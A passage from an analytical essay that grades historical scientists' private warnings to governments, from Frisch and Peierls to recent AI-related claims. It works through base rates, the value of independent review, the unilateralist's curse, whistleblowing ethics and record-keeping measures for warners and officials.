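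| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Partly right: feasible, but needed far more uranium | Partly right: a German project existed but achieved little | None known | MAUD Committee, 15 months | Probably led America to expand its work |
| Houtermans, 1941 | None separate | Partly right: he overstated the German effort | None known | None known | No clear effect |
| Flyorov, 1942 | Right | Right | Wanted work in his field | Stolen British papers | Research resumed, probably for other reasons |
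| Bohr, 1944 | Right | Right: the American lead would not last | None financial | None | Churchill and Roosevelt refused |
| Franck's committee, 1945 | Partly right: underestimated the bomb's power | Right: a Soviet bomb in about four years | Had helped to build the bomb | Scientific Panel, on a demonstration only | Officials kept to their plan |
| Sakharov, 1958–1962 | Unsettled | Partly right | Argued against his own work | Only for his published figures | Khrushchev refused; partial test ban in 1963 |
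| Meselson, 1969–1970 | Mainly argued about policy | None | None financial | Official review | Probably influenced the ban on toxins |
| Ovchinnikov, about 1971 | Partly right | Wrong about America | Wanted money for biology | Secrecy prevented one | Soviet programme expanded |
| Teller, 1983–1984 | Wrong: no working laser weapon followed | None | His laboratory's project | Auditors, years later | Officials kept his letters without a written reply |
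| Four Chinese scientists, 1986 | Too broad to grade | Partly right: heavy American spending, uncertain results | Research in their own fields | Experts, after approval | 863 Program |
| Pasechnik, 1989 | None separate | Right | Defector | Site visits, Russian admission | Western protests to Moscow |
| Alibek, 1992 | None separate | Partly right: doubtful on missiles | Defector, later in biodefence | Russian admission, Politburo papers | Influenced American defence spending |
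| Altman, from 2017 | None separate | Officials found no evidence | Wanted billions for OpenAI | Intelligence officials | No reported funding |
| Casagrande, 2023 | Partly right: correct recipe, no proof a beginner could use it | None | His firm tested AI models | Two studies, afterwards | May have helped DNA screening |
| Gladstone, 2024 | Partly right so far | Unsettled | Sold briefings | None before delivery | Government did not adopt its ban |
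| Microsoft's team, 2025 | Right | None | None obvious | Developers of the software | Most of the software repaired |
| Google's team, 2026 | Partly right: circuits confirmed, size of machine untested | None | Some owned cryptocurrencies | An open design, two months later | Others rediscovered the secret |

### Did claims about rivals fail more often?

Fourteen of these warnings make a technical claim definite enough to grade. Five of those claims were right, seven were partly right, one was wrong and one is unsettled. Fourteen of the warnings make a claim about a rival. Four of those claims were right, six were partly right, three were wrong and one is unsettled. The three wrong claims include Altman's, although officials only failed to find evidence for it and did not disprove it.

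Claims about rivals therefore failed three times as often, but four failures are too few to establish a pattern. If the failures were distributed at random among the 28 claims, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that at least three concerned rivals. The grades are also debatable, since a stricter judge could mark Houtermans wrong and a more lenient one could call Teller's claims premature.

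It is more useful to distinguish claims about what a rival could do from claims about what it was already doing. Bohr and Franck's committee were right that the Soviet Union could catch up, and they needed only physics that scientists in every country knew. Of the ten claims about what a rival was already doing, only two, Pasechnik's and Flyorov's, were fully right. Pasechnik had run one of the institutes he described, and Flyorov had noticed that a whole field had stopped publishing. Most of the other claims overstated how advanced or determined the rival was.

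All four failures came from people who wanted money or a programme, but so did several of the successes, including Harteck's and Flyorov's. The stakes column may also be biased, because historians and journalists look harder for a selfish motive once a claim has failed.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

Suppose scientists give governments 200 private warnings, of which 20 are true. Historians eventually hear about 15 of the true ones, because they led to something, and about nine of the 180 false ones, because they caused a scandal. Anyone who counts the known cases will conclude that 15 out of 24 warnings, or 63 per cent, were true, when the real figure is 10 per cent. Nobody knows how strong this effect is for private warnings, since the missing ones are in closed files or were never written down.

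A true warning can look false afterwards if a government acts on it and prevents the harm. For example, programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and people often cite the fear that computers would fail on that date as a false alarm.

Calculating an error rate requires a list that includes the failures. American weather forecasters can calculate one because they record every tornado warning. *False alarms and close calls* reports that in 2003 about one warning in four was followed by a verified tornado.

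Lists of scientific alarms are less complete. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971. He found the warnings valid in 18 cases and not in the other 13. An earlier researcher had picked the cases before the outcomes of many were known, which is better than choosing famous ones. But all of them had become public controversies, which most private warnings never do.

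Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and found the evidence still uncertain in another third.

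Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a cause. Their definition of a false positive also leaves out alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A scientist who took that claim privately to a health minister would have given a false alarm even if the minister ignored it. Mazur's book was one of four sources that supplied most of their 88 cases, so the same alarm could count as false in his study but not in theirs. None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate that an official could apply to a physicist's private warning.

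### What one warning is worth

An official can still reason with assumed numbers. Suppose 5 per cent of alleged dangers are real, and that warnings follow 80 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the unreal ones. For 1,000 alleged dangers:

| | Real | Unreal | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alleged dangers | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Those that lead to a warning | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Those that an independent reviewer also confirms | 32 | 38 | 46% |

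The first warning more than triples the probability that the danger is real, but the danger is still probably unreal, because unreal dangers far outnumbered real ones to begin with. The second row depends heavily on the starting probability. A warning would raise the probability to about 4 per cent if only 1 per cent of alleged dangers were real, and to 50 per cent if 20 per cent were real.

The third row assumes that the reviewer errs as often as the first scientist but independently. If the reviewer only repeats the first scientist, he will say yes whether or not the danger is real, and the probability stays at 17 per cent. Many real reviewers fall in between. One who repeats the first scientist half the time and judges for himself the other half would raise the probability only to 24 per cent. This lack of independence was the difficulty with Gladstone's two hundred conversations.

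A negative independent review is also useful. In this example, it brings the probability back down to 5 per cent.

A warner's stake matters because it changes the rate of false warnings. If a laboratory director would cite a rival to get money whether or not the rival existed, the claim gives the official no information. A warning from a scientist who raises the alarm about 5 per cent of unreal dangers, instead of 20 per cent, gives the official as much evidence as warnings from two of the scientists in the table.

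### Why 17 per cent can be enough

A warning that is probably wrong can still deserve an inquiry. Suppose each real danger would cause $1 billion of damage, and a full response would prevent it but cost $300 million. Ignoring all 230 warnings in the example would cost $40 billion, because 40 of the dangers are real. Responding to all of them would cost $69 billion. If the official asks an independent reviewer first and responds only when he confirms the danger, she pays $21 billion for 70 responses and misses eight real dangers, which cause $8 billion of damage. The total is $29 billion, which is $11 billion less than ignoring every warning, so an inquiry is worth up to about $48 million per warning.

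Six thousand dollars for uranium research in 1939 was cheap by this standard. But the calculation assumes that the inquiry does not leak and that the response will still work once the inquiry is over. An official who hears that an intruder is already inside a hospital's network, for example, should tell the hospital at once and investigate later.

False alarms do harm besides wasting money. Mazur lists needless fear and regulators' loss of credibility when the next risk arises. The swine flu response of 1976 caused some deaths. For weather warnings at least, *False alarms and close calls* questions the common belief that false alarms make the public less willing to respond. But a country that starts a germ weapons programme over a false alarm may keep it for twenty years, far longer than the hour a household loses by sheltering from a tornado. The inquiry into a warning should therefore be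 inexpensive and do little harm if the warning proves false.

Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recommends combining the probability of an accident with a signal's false-positive and false-negative rates, as this example does. She adds that the organisation needs channels for accurate communication and a way to filter the signals it receives. A minister who hears from scientists only through friends lacks both and has no record from which to estimate the error rates.

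### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, the head of a business intelligence firm, tried to identify which warnings are worth hearing. They call people who give such warnings Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. According to The Washington Times (2017), their "Cassandra Coefficient" has 24 factors in four groups, covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. The user scores each group as high, medium, low or absent.

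Some of the factors are sensible tests of a warning's quality, such as whether the warner is a proven expert who reasons from data. Many others explain why officials ignore warnings. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017) lists several of these, including that the event has never happened before, that officials have too many other concerns, and that the warner has an off-putting personality. Officials ignore false warnings for the same reasons, so these factors don't help distinguish true warnings from false ones. Szilard, for example, annoyed Byrnes but was right about Soviet uranium.

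Some bad warnings would have scored well on the factors that do concern quality. Teller was a proven expert with test data, and Ovchinnikov was among the leading biochemists in his country. The coefficient can also underrate a warning that Clarke and Eddy count as a success. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who invests for a living, applied the factors to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund and arrived at a fairly low priority. The blogger suspected that Clarke and Eddy would score some factors differently, which is a problem because two officials could use the same list and reach opposite conclusions. Garber notes that Clarke and Eddy chose to rely on an analyst's judgement instead of a formula.

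The bigger weakness is the choice of cases. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke describes experts who foresaw Hurricane Katrina's flooding, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Madoff's collapse, and writes that all were ignored. A study only of ignored experts who were right cannot show how they differed from ignored experts who were wrong. Bayesian Investor points out that thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and that the one who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 looked much like the others beforehand. The one useful comparison the blogger found in the book was a man in Japan who did persuade a nuclear operator to prepare for a larger tsunami, but the only difference the blogger could find was that he had been more confident, or perhaps louder.

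Hindsight also makes a warning's advice look better than it was. Clarke and Eddy say Robert Ford, the American ambassador to Syria, warned in 2012 of the rise of the Islamic State, and they argue that arming the moderate opposition as he advised would have prevented it. The Washington Times' reviewer doubts this because that opposition also included Islamists. Ford may have been right about the danger and wrong about the remedy, since later events showed only that the danger was real.

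Mazur's approach was better because he compared true alarms with false ones. Alarms were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they did not appear amid a run of other health scares. How hard the source or the press promoted them made no difference. With only 31 cases, these are weak clues, and Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides had neither sign of a true alarm. An agency could test such clues fairly by asking officials to score a mixture of old true and false warnings with the names and outcomes removed.

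Clarke and Eddy also want a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no department is handling. Such an office would be useful even if their coefficient is not. For most of 2021, officials told the Harris brothers that AI was another team's responsibility.

### When several people know the same secret

A scientist deciding whether to speak faces a different problem from the official's if colleagues know the same thing and have kept quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group of well-meaning people will disclose too much if each acts on their own judgement.

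Suppose five researchers know how to make a virus more dangerous, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The others cannot undo that mistake, because published information cannot be taken back. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

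Bostrom and colleagues derived the unilateralist's curse from a problem in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also uses this problem to explain the curse. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a researcher who alone favours disclosure should ask why the others don't. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to work out how cautious each person should be. In it, the value of acting and the errors in judging that value both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people able to act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. They also consider simpler rules, such as taking a majority vote or letting the tallest person decide.

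The unilateralist's curse applies more strongly to publication than to a private warning, because an official who receives a mistaken warning can still decline to act. But a warning that starts an arms programme may be as hard to undo as publication. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, who told colleagues about the possibility of a uranium bomb after war broke out in 1939 and, they write, "unilaterally triggered" the British project. This overstates his role, since George Thomson had already warned the government that spring, and Frisch and Peierls's memorandum revived official interest a year later.

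Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one person can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. Szilard's pact to delay publication was such a plan, since the French could end it by refusing.

A more common failure is for everyone to wait for someone else. Suppose five engineers see a real danger, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of reporting it because each assumes that another will. The chance that nobody reports it is again 59 per cent. If there had been only one witness, with a 60 per cent chance of reporting the danger, the chance of silence would have been 40 per cent, so the four extra witnesses make the danger more likely to go unreported.

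These two errors call for opposite advice. A rule of going along with colleagues prevents necessary disclosures as well as rash ones. Bostrom and colleagues accept that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, makes this its main objection. The examples suffer from hindsight bias, though.

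Colleagues' silence is evidence that they disagree with a warning only if they are free to speak. If any of five engineers would lose their job for reporting a danger, the four who say nothing may still agree with the fifth. Her best first step is to ask them. If they share her concern, they can agree on who will report it and by what date. If they don't, she can report it to one competent official, mention the disagreement, and leave the decision about publication to people who have heard both sides.

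### When is a warning permitted, and when is it a duty?

Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the business ethicist Richard De George's rule of thumb for engineers who want to go public about an unsafe product. It has five conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has told his superiors.
3. If they do nothing, he has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.
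4. He has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. He has strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

Meeting the first three conditions makes disclosure permissible, and meeting all five makes it a duty. TU Delft teaches a version that covers harm from an organisation's policy as well as its products. The distinction between permission and duty allows for the risks to the whistleblower. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), employers have demoted, bullied and fired whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers have gone to prison.

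The philosopher Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this standard theory fits the facts badly. It treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when the personal sacrifice is reasonable. But whistleblowers often suffer heavily for speaking out and seldom prevent harm, and the wrongs they reveal do not always cause the kind of harm the theory requires. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. A member of an organisation must disclose what she knows if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that it is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. This duty does not depend on whether disclosure will succeed. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases he uses against it.

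A hypothetical case shows how the two accounts apply to dangerous work that is legal in the country where it is done. A private company is developing a vaccine that spreads from one wild bat to the next. A virologist on the team finds that the vaccine virus sometimes grows in human cells and fears that it could start an epidemic. Her manager and then the board listen to her, and they decide to release the vaccine on an island.

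Under De George's first three conditions, she may go public if the harm she foresees is serious enough, but she probably has no duty to. Her cell cultures might convince an impartial virologist that a risk exists, but not that the release is wrong. Since the project is legal, she may also lack strong evidence that publicity would stop it. Oddly, this makes the duty to warn weakest where the government has made no rules.

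But De George was writing about going public. A confidential warning to a health ministry does the company much less damage than a newspaper article, so it should need less evidence. If the virologist puts the chance of human infection at 17 per cent, she cannot convince anyone that an epidemic is coming, but she has a good reason to ask for an inquiry. De George's third condition may also be too demanding for a private warning if the release is next week and the board doesn't meet for a month.

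On Davis's account, the law is not decisive. If the company has hidden the cell cultures from the islanders, it is wronging them, and the virologist who made the virus is helping. She must speak even if nobody can stop the release. Resigning might not end her complicity, because the company would still use her virus. But if the company has told the islanders everything and they have agreed, she and the board may only disagree about a risk. In that case, on Davis's account, she has no duty to warn anyone, however many people the epidemic might kill. A visiting scientist who sees the results but did not work on them has no such duty either.

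Neither account requires a warning when honest people are doing something lawful that might go very badly, which is probably the case that matters most for dual-use research. An ordinary duty to help others when it takes little sacrifice would cover this case better. If the virologist can write to the ministry without losing her job, she should, and so should the visitor. By making a warning safer, legal protection can therefore turn a permission to warn into a duty.

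### Making warners and officials answerable

Someone who warns a government privately asks to influence it without public scrutiny. Six measures would restore some of that scrutiny. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a warning of a few pages.

| Measure | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A few hours | A document that someone could leak |
| Declared interests | Minutes | May reveal a confidential contract or employer |
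| Separate confidence for each claim | An hour or two | Almost none |
| Independent review | Days to months | At least one more person knows |
| Right of correction | Days, each time | The warner may see part of the official's file |
| Dated reply | Less than a day of an official's time | May hint at what the government knows or plans |

A signed record lets others check later what the warner claimed. Woodruff left no such record with Nitze, and none is public for Altman's claims about China. CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025), a review of a book of case studies, reports that several of the case studies recommend stating warnings directly and in a separate document, so that busy readers don't miss them. An employee who fears retaliation could sign a copy that one named officer keeps sealed. The official who receives the warning should also sign, to confirm what it said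 and when it arrived.

Declaring interests is the easiest of the six and would have helped most with the requests for money. Google's researchers declared theirs publicly. A declaration should include grants, shares and jobs the warner hopes to get. The official should also make one if his department would run the proposed programme.

Einstein stated his confidence in a chain reaction and in a bomb separately, but he used words, and numbers are clearer. If a scientist is 90 per cent sure that a weapon would work and 30 per cent sure that a rival is building one, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is 27 per cent. An official who reads only the first figure could approve a crash programme that makes sense only if both judgements are true. The estimates may be poor, but an agency that keeps them can later check which scientists' estimates were accurate.

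Independent review takes the most time and compromises secrecy the most. The MAUD Committee took 15 months, and Britain could wait that long only because a bomb would take years to build. When the danger is more immediate, one reviewer with two days is much better than none. A physicist should check the physics and an intelligence analyst should check the claim about the rival, and neither needs to see the whole file. Each reviewer should write down a conclusion before learning what the first scientist's friends think.

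A warner who finds an error should be able to withdraw the claim without embarrassment, and a critic such as Woodruff should be able to attach his objections to the original warning. The warner should also see how officials have summarised the message, so that she can correct any mistakes. Roosevelt, Churchill and Bush all misunderstood Bohr's proposal, and he could have corrected Bush's version quickly. If the summary contains intelligence the warner is not allowed to see, an official can show her only the sentences that describe her own claims.

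A dated reply makes the recipient of a warning answerable. Franck's committee never got one. Without revealing any secrets, the reply could state who read the warning, whether that person had the authority to act, and when someone will review it. If the government knows that the claim about a rival is false but cannot explain why, it can at least say that it does not accept the claim, so that the scientist stops repeating it as settled.

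This paperwork could frighten off a nervous scientist, and an urgent warning should not wait for it. She can telephone first and sign the record the next day. The records could stay secret for 25 years, as long as the office keeps the foolish warnings along with the good ones so that historians eventually have both.
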